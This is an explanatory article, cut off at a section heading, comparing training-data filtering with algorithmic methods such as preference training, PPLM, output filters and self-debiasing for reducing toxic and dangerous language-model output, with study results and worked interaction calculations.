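# Curating training data or changing the algorithm: which reduces harmful AI outputs better, and do the two work together?

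## What are the two approaches, and what would make them complementary?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that can hurt people, such as insults, stereotypes, or practical help for someone planning violence. Developers can reduce such output in two broad ways: by changing what the model learns from, which is called data curation, or by leaving the data alone and changing how the model learns or runs. Several large developers now do both. It is hard to establish how much each approach contributes and whether one makes the other unnecessary, partly because "harmful output" covers several problems.

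### How a model is made, and where each approach acts

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit a huge corpus, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the answers that people, or a program standing in for them, rate higher. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After training, a decoding rule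 produces text by repeatedly using the model's probabilities to pick a token and appending it.

Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, went through all of these stages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, after the company removed near-duplicates, "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information. Reflection then fine-tuned a copy of the model as a safety "teacher". Safety examples made up 1.6% of this teacher's supervised data, and safety tasks had a 5% weight in its reinforcement learning. Finally, Reflection trained the released model to match both this teacher and a second one built for capability. In Reflection's own conversational test, the released model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. The 88.9% results from all these steps combined, so the filter's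 contribution cannot be determined from that figure alone. It was probably small, because the filter targeted explicit content and personal data.

Data curation is any deliberate change to the training data. The most common form is filtering, which removes harmful documents or individual tokens before training. Other forms rewrite, label, add or reweight examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists reasons for curation that have little to do with harmful output, including copyright, privacy and the removal of duplicates. An algorithmic method changes the training objective, the weights, the internal activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output) or the decoding rule, and leaves the original training data unchanged.

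| Stage | Data curation | Algorithmic methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Filter, rewrite, label or reweight the corpus | Change the training objective |
| Fine-tuning | Remove or edit fine-tuning examples | Preference training; debiasing objectives; unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge the model already has |
| Running the model | None, since training is over | Steering, which shifts activations along the direction of a concept; decoding rules |

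The last row affects cost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, classes both safety training and data curation as expensive, because they need a lot of computing power, large datasets and access to the training pipeline. Prompting a finished model, or screening what goes in and out of it, needs none of these. A small company that downloads someone else's model can change its decoding rule in an afternoon, but it cannot filter the data the model was trained on.

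### Where the line blurs

A data filter is itself an algorithm, often a trained one, but it affects the finished model only by removing text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms, which came to 8.42% of the corpus. In the fuller version of the pipeline, the flagged documents go on to a small neural network, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

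The two approaches overlap in preference training too, since it depends on curated examples even though most people would call it algorithmic. To build Beam's supervised safety data, Reflection AI gave a model the company's safety policy and had it write several candidate answers to each request. A second model filtered out the candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones, and a third model rewrote the rest.

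The examples can also teach a model the wrong behavior. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs in Dolci, a widely used open dataset of preferred and rejected answers, reward compliance with unsafe requests. An 8-billion-parameter model scored worse on a safety test after preference training on Dolci than before it.

The same authors treat filtering and several algorithmic methods as one operation performed in different places. They start from a standard result. Preference training maximises a reward while a penalty holds the model near its starting point, and the best attainable model obeys

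new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the answers raters prefer also tend to flatter the user. The reward then contains a term for flattery, and the formula makes flattering answers more likely. A developer can cancel that term in four ways:

- **Filtering** drops the examples in which flattery explains the preference.
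- **Inoculation prompting** puts a request for flattery into the prompt during training and takes it out afterwards, so that the model need not learn flattery as a general habit.
- **Activation steering** pushes the activations towards flattery during training, to the same end.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a flattery score *s* from the reward *r*, leaving *r* − λ*s*, with λ setting how much to subtract.

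Although the four methods are equivalent in theory, in their tests filtering single tokens was less effective than the other three against traits that spread over a whole answer.

So the division is partly a convention. A workable one is to classify an intervention by what differs between two otherwise identical models. If only the training text differs, the intervention is curation, even if a sophisticated classifier selected the text. Preference training, including its examples, counts as an algorithmic method, but editing those examples counts as curation of fine-tuning data. Inoculation prompting could count as either.

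### How the question arose

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) objected to training ever larger models on whatever the web offered. They argued that web text over-represents some groups and their views. For example, the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. The paper recommended that developers budget for curation and documentation at the start of a project and collect only as much data as they could document.

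Bender and colleagues preferred a "thoughtful process of deciding what to put in" to weeding things out afterwards, and they criticised the usual kind of filtering. One large corpus, for example, left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Such a rule removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) agreed that careful dataset building is important. They also agreed that word lists fail, but gave different reasons. A hateful sentence can consist entirely of innocent words, and banning words keeps the model from learning about the topics around them. They objected that curation at the scale of a large model is "extremely resource intensive" and that each desired behaviour might need its own dataset and therefore its own model.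 They proposed self-debiasing as an additional mechanism. It is a decoding rule that uses the model's own recognition of undesirable text to make such text less likely, without changing the data or weights. The original disagreement was therefore about whether curation can be the only remedy, and neither side claimed that one approach should replace the other.

Some of the drawbacks of curation have since become smaller. In O'Brien and colleagues' filtering pipeline, the classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model, and the whole run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes curation as "effective, cheap, but insufficient alone". Filtering the training images lowered the rate of unsafe pictures in response to adversarial prompts from 28.2% to 18.3%, with no measurable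 loss of quality.

These figures answer only part of the 2021 objection. Running a filter is cheap, but a developer benefits only by pretraining a model on the filtered corpus, and may have to pretrain again after later deciding that another behaviour is unacceptable. Bender and colleagues also asked for people to choose and document sources, rather than for automatic filtering. That would cost far more than a keyword search, and the newer figures don't cover it.

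### Harmful tendencies and dangerous knowledge

The 2021 papers were mostly about biased and abusive language, but research on filtering now also covers *dangerous knowledge*, meaning facts and skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. This differs from a *tendency*, which is a disposition to produce a certain kind of output. Examples of tendencies include toxic language (rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit text), social stereotypes, readiness to go along with a dangerous request, and habits picked up in fine-tuning. A model can have dangerous knowledge without harmful tendencies, or the reverse. The EU's code of practice for AI developers makes a similar distinction, requiring them to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

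O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to think that precise knowledge and behavioral tendencies respond differently to filtering. Their models, trained without the suspect biology, still lacked that knowledge after long attempts to teach it. When other groups filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues propose that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so deleting those documents removes its source. A tendency to be rude or compliant does not need precise knowledge, and there may be no small set of documents to delete.

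They present this as a suspicion, and that caution seems right because the results being compared come from different research groups, filters and model sizes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic about tendencies. It credits work on pretraining data with providing strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful tendencies.

The distinction between a tendency and knowledge affects how to read an experiment. Researchers measure a tendency by counting harmful outputs, and the ideal count is zero. They measure knowledge with tests such as WMDP-Bio, the standard one for biology. It offers four options per question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and a fall from 50% to 25% means the test no longer detects any knowledge. A single document can restore missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered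 models could still use dangerous biology when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A suppressed tendency is more likely to return through a cleverly worded request or further training.

The distinction also affects whether the two approaches help or hinder each other. An algorithm that steers a model away from abusive text relies on the model's ability to recognise abuse, which may be poor if the model has never seen any. The dependence is less obvious for dangerous knowledge, though a model might refuse questions about a subject more reliably if it knows the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens from pretraining made later refusal training work better, whereas removing whole documents made the model harder to control.

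### Complementary, substitutes or antagonistic

Researchers use "complementary" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls safety fine-tuning and pretraining filters complementary, meaning only that both are ways to make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues use the word for filtering and circuit breaking because each stops some attacks that the other lets through. Circuit breaking is a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. A stricter meaning requires testing four versions of the same model on the same prompts. Let *y* be the harm rate, the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. Its first subscript is for curation and its second is for the algorithm. The percentages below are invented.

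| | No algorithmic method | Algorithmic method added |
|---|---|---|
| **Original data** | y00 = 40% | y01 = 30% |
| **Curated data** | y10 = 30% | y11 = 22% |

Two methods are complementary if y11 is lower than both y10 and y01, as it is here. They are substitutes if y11 is about equal to the lower of the two, because adding the other method to the better one then has no benefit. They are antagonistic if y11 is higher than the lower of the two, because adding the other method then undoes some of the better one's benefit. If the other three rates stayed the same, this pair would be substitutes at a y11 of 30% and antagonistic at 34%.

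These labels leave open whether each method works as well in company as it does alone. That is the question of interaction, and epidemiologists, who have long faced it with pairs of risk factors, have two standard answers. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, set out both. The additive measure is

y11 − y10 − y01 + y00 = 22 − 30 − 30 + 40 = +2 percentage points.

Each method alone removes 10 points. If the reductions simply added up, the pair would remove 20 and leave 20%. It leaves 22%, so the combination falls 2 points short. (For harm rates, a positive number means that the methods achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects.) The multiplicative prediction is

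y10 × y01 / y00 = 30 × 30 / 40 = 22.5%.

Here each method alone leaves three quarters of the harm, so if their effects multiply, the two together should leave three quarters of three quarters of 40%, or 22.5%. The combination leaves 22%. That is slightly worse than expected if the two reductions add and slightly better than expected if they multiply, though only a very large test could detect the half-point difference in the second case.

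VanderWeele and Knol show the same conflict in real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those only exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for those with both. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points above the additive prediction but only 0.78 times what the product rule predicts. VanderWeele and Knol also cite a general result that if two factors both have any effect, they must interact on at least one scale. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a claim that filtering and an algorithm "interact" unless the scale is given.

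The better scale depends on the decision. VanderWeele and Knol favour the additive scale for allocating scarce treatment, because it measures effects in numbers of cases. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* also treats the additive scale as more relevant for prevention, and it deals with factors that lower a risk, as safety methods do. In the invented example, adding the algorithm prevents 10 harmful answers per 100 prompts in the uncurated model but only 8 in the curated one. A developer weighing the cost of the algorithm should care about that drop, even though the proportion of harmful answers it removes rises slightly, from 25% to about 27%.

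But the additive scale can give impossible predictions when methods are strong. If each method alone cut the rate from 40% to 15%, their reductions would sum to 50 points and the additive prediction would be −10%. Two methods that good will always seem to fall short of the additive prediction. The product rule never predicts a negative rate, and it matches a natural picture of independence in which each method catches a fixed share of the harmful outputs that reach it. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, pass on the advice of medical reporting guidelines to give both scales, which is sensible here too. However, their term "antagonism" needs care because it covers any combined effect smaller than the sum. The invented pair is therefore antagonistic on the additive scale, even though using both methods beats using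 either one by 8 points.

All four rates are needed to tell how the two approaches combine. In *No Safe Dose*, filtering the training data lowered the image generators' unsafe rate from 28.2% to 18.3%, and adding a safety-aligned text encoder (the component that converts the written prompt into numbers) lowered it further to 9.6%. The missing rate is y01, for the safer encoder with unfiltered data. If y01 were 19.5%, the two reductions would add exactly; at 14.8%, the product rule would hold exactly; at 9.6%, the filter would be redundant once the encoder was in place.

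A model can also achieve a low harm rate by refusing nearly everything. Reflection AI reports that during reinforcement learning, Beam's safety teacher became 8.3% better, in relative terms, at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. A second table, with the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests in the same four cells, would show whether a combination that looks complementary has just made the model less willing to answer.

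## What happens when toxic text is removed from the training data?

Filtering toxic text out of a pretraining corpus makes the model produce less of it. In experiments published between 2021 and 2023, the strictest filters cut the rate of toxic output by about half. They also removed a large part of the corpus, most of it harmless, and left the models worse at predicting ordinary text and at recognising abuse.

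### How a toxicity filter works

The simplest filter deletes every document that contains a word on a blocklist. The best-documented case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. Their blocklist came from a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released versions of C4 with and without the blocklist applied. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

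A classifier judges whole passages instead of single words. Researchers mostly use Perspective API, a service that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on human-rated online comments. It scores each text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that this score is a probability. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily nastier.

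The developer then picks a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of C4's documents with a threshold of 0.2, 57% with 0.1 and 22% with 0.05. The same threshold can have very different effects on two corpora. Only 0.6% of the documents in standard C4 score 0.5 or more. But in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) lost 24% of the data when they applied a threshold of 0.5 to a version of C4 without the blocklist. The missing blocklist explains some of that gap, though probably not all of it.

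Finally, the developer pretrains a new model on the remaining text. Each of Welbl and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models took about five days to train on 128 specialised processor cores. The experiments below all removed whole documents, though some newer filters delete only single tokens.

### Why most removals can be false alarms

Two numbers describe a filter's accuracy. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are toxic. *Recall* is the share of all toxic documents that the filter removes. Lowering the threshold for removal raises recall but usually lowers precision, which can become much lower when toxic text is rare.

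Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 20,000 toxic documents (2%) and 980,000 harmless ones. The error rates in this example are invented.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents removed | 10,000 (50%) | 18,000 (90%) |
| Harmless documents removed | 4,900 (0.5%) | 98,000 (10%) |
| Precision | 67% | 16% |
| Recall | 50% | 90% |
| Toxic share of what remains | 1.0% | 0.2% |

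With the low threshold, the classifier correctly labels nine in ten toxic documents and nine in ten harmless ones. But 98,000 of the 116,000 documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1. A developer with plenty of text might accept this, since the high threshold leaves half of the toxic documents in the data. The tradeoff is worse if most of the wrongly removed documents come from one kind of writer or cover one kind of subject.

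Real filters can be less precise than this. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short "trigger phrases" expressing views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American." They added each phrase after the opening text of every document and used a language model to calculate the phrase's log-likelihood, log *p*(phrase | document). A high value suggests the document expresses similar views. They ranked the corpus by this value, and eleven colleagues read a sample.

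The readers judged 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful and 83% to be harmless. Another 5.9% discussed or opposed harmful views. Among the documents to be kept, 0.7% were harmful. If the proposed group was the top tenth of the ranking, as the paper's description suggests, the filter would have caught roughly 61% of the harmful documents. The final threshold removed only 3.7% of the data, so a larger share of what it removed may have been harmful. Phrases about politics also found harmful text more reliably than phrases about sexism or homophobia, so a filter of this kind catches some types of harmful text better than others.

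### What filtering did to the models

The main experiments are dated. The models that researchers trained on filtered data or detoxified had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and none received the preference training that chatbots now get.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) first measured how much toxic text there was to remove. They scored two collections of web pages for toxicity, each with about 8 million pages gathered from links on Reddit. In GPT-2's training data, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in an open recreation of that data. OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit forums, but at least 40,000 of GPT-2's documents had also been shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit quarantined.

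The same team created the test that most later work relies on. In this test, a model continues each of 100,000 sentence openings from the web 25 times. The usual measure is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more for toxicity. For harmless openings, GPT-2's share was 48%. Further pretraining on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%, while further pretraining on toxic ones raised it to 77%. Banning a list of swearwords from the output only lowered it to 43%. PPLM, an algorithm that shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it writes, achieved the best result, 17%, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

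Training an existing model further on cleaner text takes far fewer steps than training a new one, and Ngo and colleagues compared the results. Their unfiltered model, with 355 million parameters, had a maximum toxicity score of 0.93. A blocklist lowered this to 0.88, and adding the trigger-phrase filter lowered it to 0.78. When they instead trained the finished blocklist model on the fully filtered text for another 30,000 steps, the score was 0.80. Training a new model took 360,000 steps.

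The blocklist also made the model worse at predicting ordinary sentences, but adding the trigger-phrase filter reversed more than half of that loss. Ngo and colleagues suspected that the test partly caused the remaining gap, because 2.3% of its examples contained blocklisted words. Their check did not support this, because a model trained on blocklist-filtered text still did worse than one trained on unfiltered text after they removed those examples.

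#### Filtering the data or filtering the output

Welbl and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of the two approaches. They combined training filters with PPLM and with an output filter, which generates up to four continuations and stops at the first one that a classifier rates as safe. If none passes, it returns the least toxic. The table gives the share of openings for which the model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

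| | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |

The output filter alone reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter, which had discarded 78% of the documents. The comparison even favoured the training filter, because Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API both to select the training data and to grade the results. The output filter used a different classifier.

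The two filters are complementary in the strict sense that using both works better than using either alone. For toxic openings, the product rule predicts 41 × 31 / 87 = 15%, and the measured figure is 8%. Most of this gap probably arises because an opening counts as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is. If every opening carried the same risk, which is a crude assumption, the four rates (87%, 41%, 31% and 8%) would correspond to 7.8%, 2.1%, 1.5% and 0.33% of single continuations. The product rule then predicts 0.39%, close to the actual 0.33%. On this reading, each filter catches about the same fraction of toxic output whether or not the other is present.

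The training filter made models much worse at predicting text. The most heavily filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its prediction error rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic.

#### Losing the ability to recognise toxicity

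Some of that loss is intended, since a developer may not mind a model that predicts insults badly. But models also help moderate online discussions, which requires them to recognise insults. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text, then measured how often each produced toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hate speech and tested how well it separated toxic from harmless text. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4, without the blocklist.

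| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any blocklisted word | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | not reported |
| Toxicity score *below* 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

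The classifier worked better than the blocklist because it reduced toxic output almost as much while removing 14% of the data instead of 21%. The model's ability to recognise toxic text fell only slightly until the strictest threshold, where the loss was mostly on deliberately difficult examples. On the hardest test, its score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6 (guessing would score 50). Fine-tuning on labelled hate speech did not reverse the drop.

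Filtering also shrinks the corpus. This is unlikely to fully explain the poorer question answering, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it could. They also tried quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and selected websites. One of these filters discarded 54% of the data, yet the model trained on the rest answered questions slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered data.

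Quality filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, because they are well edited but contain a lot of swearing and sex. A developer who filters for quality alone may therefore get a more capable but more toxic model.

Longpre and colleagues argue from these results that developers should prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and curb toxic output later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further by deliberately adding toxic text, then steering the model away from it. The argument is strongest for a company that runs its own model, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the output filter.

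### Whose text the filters remove

False alarms are more common for some dialects than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each document in C4 with a model trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because web pages differ from tweets, but labeling errors would have to be very uneven across dialects to produce such a gap.

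In a sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist removed, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual pages. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

Filtering with a classifier reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well. After classifier-based filtering, the models predicted both worse, with a larger decline for text about women. Their predictions also worsened more for African American English than for White-aligned English, which the unfiltered model already predicted better.

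Algorithmic methods that leave the pretraining data alone can cause this harm too, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, including PPLM and further training on non-toxic comments. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mention minority identities. When the researchers gave the models prompts in African American English, human judges also found the continuations less fluent and more likely to change the subject.

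Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. The people who rate comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. A training filter and an output filter that learned from the same labels will share these errors. Switching from one filter to the other won't fix them, but better labels would help both.

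### What the automatic scores miss

Researchers usually score a model's outputs with the same classifiers that filtered its training data, which makes strong filtering hard to judge. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. The raters confirmed that all the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, they judged that most continuations with a Perspective API toxicity score above 0.75 were harmless.

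As real toxicity becomes rare, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". The score therefore exaggerates how much toxicity remains. It can also exaggerate the benefit of filtering further, because a lower score may only mean that the model's output no longer mentions gay people.

Automatic scores can also differ between groups when human ratings do not. When Welbl and colleagues had the filtered model continue tweets, the automatic toxicity measure was 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters found similar toxicity for the two dialects, but they rated only 100 continuations for each, so they could have missed a modest difference.

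### How these findings stand now

Developers still filter, as Reflection AI did with Beam, but they publish less about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. They found that openly documented filtering surged after the criticism of 2021, and that interest then shifted to measures applied after pretraining. They found no mention of filtering for harmful text in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, for example. The developers of these models may have filtered anyway, but outsiders cannot check what they removed.

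Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on samples of web pages from August 2024, looking at sentences or documents that mention identifiable people. One popular toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. Most toxicity filters still removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, partly because they flagged sentences about pornographic actors. The choice of classifier therefore matters as much as the threshold, and a result from one toxicity filter may not hold for another.

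Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures also help to explain why quality filters made Longpre and colleagues' models more toxic. A filter that favoured pages like those linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the harmful ones, so harmful sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models on the filtered text, so their study does not show how the filters affect current models.

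Filtering methods have improved for other kinds of harm. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about dangerous biology, they chose to remove too much rather than too little. To limit the damage, in one version they replaced the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. A toxicity filter could use the same method to put back harmless pages about sex education or gay marriage. It would help less with text in African American English, because a classifier that mistakes the dialect for abuse would not clear those pages.

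## Can a model suppress harmful output when its training data is left alone?

A model can largely suppress toxic language when its training data is left alone. Several algorithms cut toxic output by half or more in models trained on ordinary web text. Some act while the model writes, and others adjust its weights in a short extra round of training. Each needs a way to tell toxic text from harmless text, which can come from the model itself, a second model or labelled examples. These methods make generation slower or the text less fluent, and they often leave a model that could still write abuse if someone removed the safeguard.

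### Self-diagnosis

The cheapest option is to ask the model itself. Schick and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise abusive text without any training for the task, an ability they call self-diagnosis. They put a text in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and looked at the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The model's estimate is

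p(threat | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 6% and "No" 2%, with the rest spread over other words, the estimate is 75%.

The test covered six attributes that Perspective API also scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each attribute, the researchers took the 10,000 machine-written sentences that Perspective API rated highest and the 10,000 it rated lowest, so guessing would get half of them right.

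Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 averaged 87.3%. Some of the remaining errors may come from Perspective API, whose toxicity scores have a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings, about the same as GPT2-XL's correlation with Perspective API (0.64). But the test was fairly easy, because it left out every sentence with a middling score.

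The wording of the question mattered too. Almost all the models did much worse without the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", and the smaller ones could not recognise "toxic language" unless the prompt defined it.

### Self-debiasing

A developer could use self-diagnosis to discard toxic texts and generate new ones, but that wastes computation and fails if the model's output is nearly always toxic. Schick and colleagues' second algorithm, self-debiasing, therefore intervenes as the model chooses each word.

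It runs the model twice. The first run uses the ordinary prompt. The second puts a sentence in front of the prompt that encourages the unwanted attribute, such as "The following text contains a threat:". For each possible next word *w*, the algorithm calculates

Δ(*w*) = p(*w* | prompt) − p(*w* | encouraging sentence and prompt).

If Δ is negative, the encouragement has made the word more likely, which suggests the word contributes to the unwanted attribute. The algorithm then multiplies the word's ordinary probability by exp(λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Δ is zero or positive, the probability stays the same. Finally, the algorithm rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the experiments, the penalty factor never fell below 0.01, so no word became impossible.

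Suppose that the prompt is "My new neighbour is a" and only three words can follow. The first two columns of numbers are invented.

| Next word | Ordinary probability | With encouragement to be rude | Δ | Penalty factor (λ = 10) | New probability (λ = 10) | New probability (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 60% | 35% | +0.25 | 1 | 77% | 95% |
| bore | 20% | 22% | −0.02 | 0.82 | 21% | 4% |
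| idiot | 20% | 43% | −0.23 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.3% |

With λ = 10, "idiot" nearly disappears and "bore" hardly changes. With λ = 100, "bore" also becomes rare, although the encouragement had barely affected it. Schick and colleagues also found that the algorithm often suppressed harmless words in practice.

The method encourages the bad behaviour first instead of forbidding it because models of that time handled negation poorly. A prompt that begins "The following text is not racist" also makes race a likely topic, since nobody would say that about a sentence on the weather. The indirect method leaves the relative probabilities of all unsuspicious words unchanged.

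The algorithm can also suppress several attributes at once by calculating Δ for each and using the lowest value. Each attribute needs its own run of the model, so suppressing six attributes takes seven runs per word instead of one. The user chooses which attributes to list, so a crime novelist could leave out violence.

### How well self-debiasing works, alone and in combination

The main test used GPT2-XL and 1,225 sentence openings that tend to provoke very toxic continuations. The rates below are averages over the six attributes, and the perplexity figures are for Wikipedia text.

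| Method | Continuations with an undesired attribute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Further training on clean text | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Further training on clean text and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 25.0% | 18.9 |
| Banned words | 27.2% | not reported |
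| Banned words and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 22.2% | not reported |

Schick and colleagues combined self-debiasing with two other methods, further training and a word ban. Only the further training is data curation. It used 10,000 web documents that Perspective API had rated as unlikely to have any of the six attributes. The ban stopped the model from writing any of 403 words during decoding, so adding self-debiasing to it combines two algorithms.

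The additive interactions are

clean text: 25.0 − 28.8 − 32.8 + 39.4 = +2.8 percentage points

banned words: 22.2 − 28.8 − 27.2 + 39.4 = +5.6 percentage points.

Both pairs are complementary, but the methods overlap. Self-debiasing removes 10.6 points from the untreated model, 7.8 after the clean-text training and 5.0 with the ban. The combinations also fall short of the product rule, which predicts 24.0% and 19.9%. The overlap is probably greater with the ban because both methods lower the probability of swearwords.

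The table also shows that a developer could do better by strengthening self-debiasing than by adding this form of curation. Self-debiasing with λ = 50 reaches 20.8% on its own, against 25.0% for the weaker setting plus clean text, with almost the same perplexity. This is weak evidence about curation in general, because ten thousand documents are very little text compared with a pretraining corpus, and the model had already learned from the toxic text in its original data.

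Human ratings confirmed the effect. With λ = 100, three raters judged each continuation of 100 openings. On average, they found an undesired attribute in 25.2% of the untreated model's continuations and in 12.7% after self-debiasing. Perspective API's figures for the same texts were 43.8% and 19.7%, so it overestimated how common the attributes were but measured a similar relative reduction. The raters also found the treated text slightly more fluent (87% against 83%), despite its higher perplexity. The algorithm's suppression of harmless words may therefore matter less to readers than the perplexity figures suggest.

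Self-debiasing was less effective against stereotypes. Schick and colleagues tested it on three small models that fill gaps in sentences. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a few words, one sentence more stereotypical than the other. An unbiased model would rate the more stereotypical sentence as more likely in 50% of pairs. Self-debiasing lowered the figure from 60.5% to 56.8% for BERT-base, 59.7% to 56.4% for BERT-large, and 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa.

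All three models got worse on sexual orientation. In some of those pairs, both sentences are insulting, one to gay people and the other to straight people, so a prompt that encourages discrimination doesn't separate them. RoBERTa improved most overall, and Schick and colleagues suspect it recognised bias better because it had seen more biased text in training.

### Recognising harm is not enough

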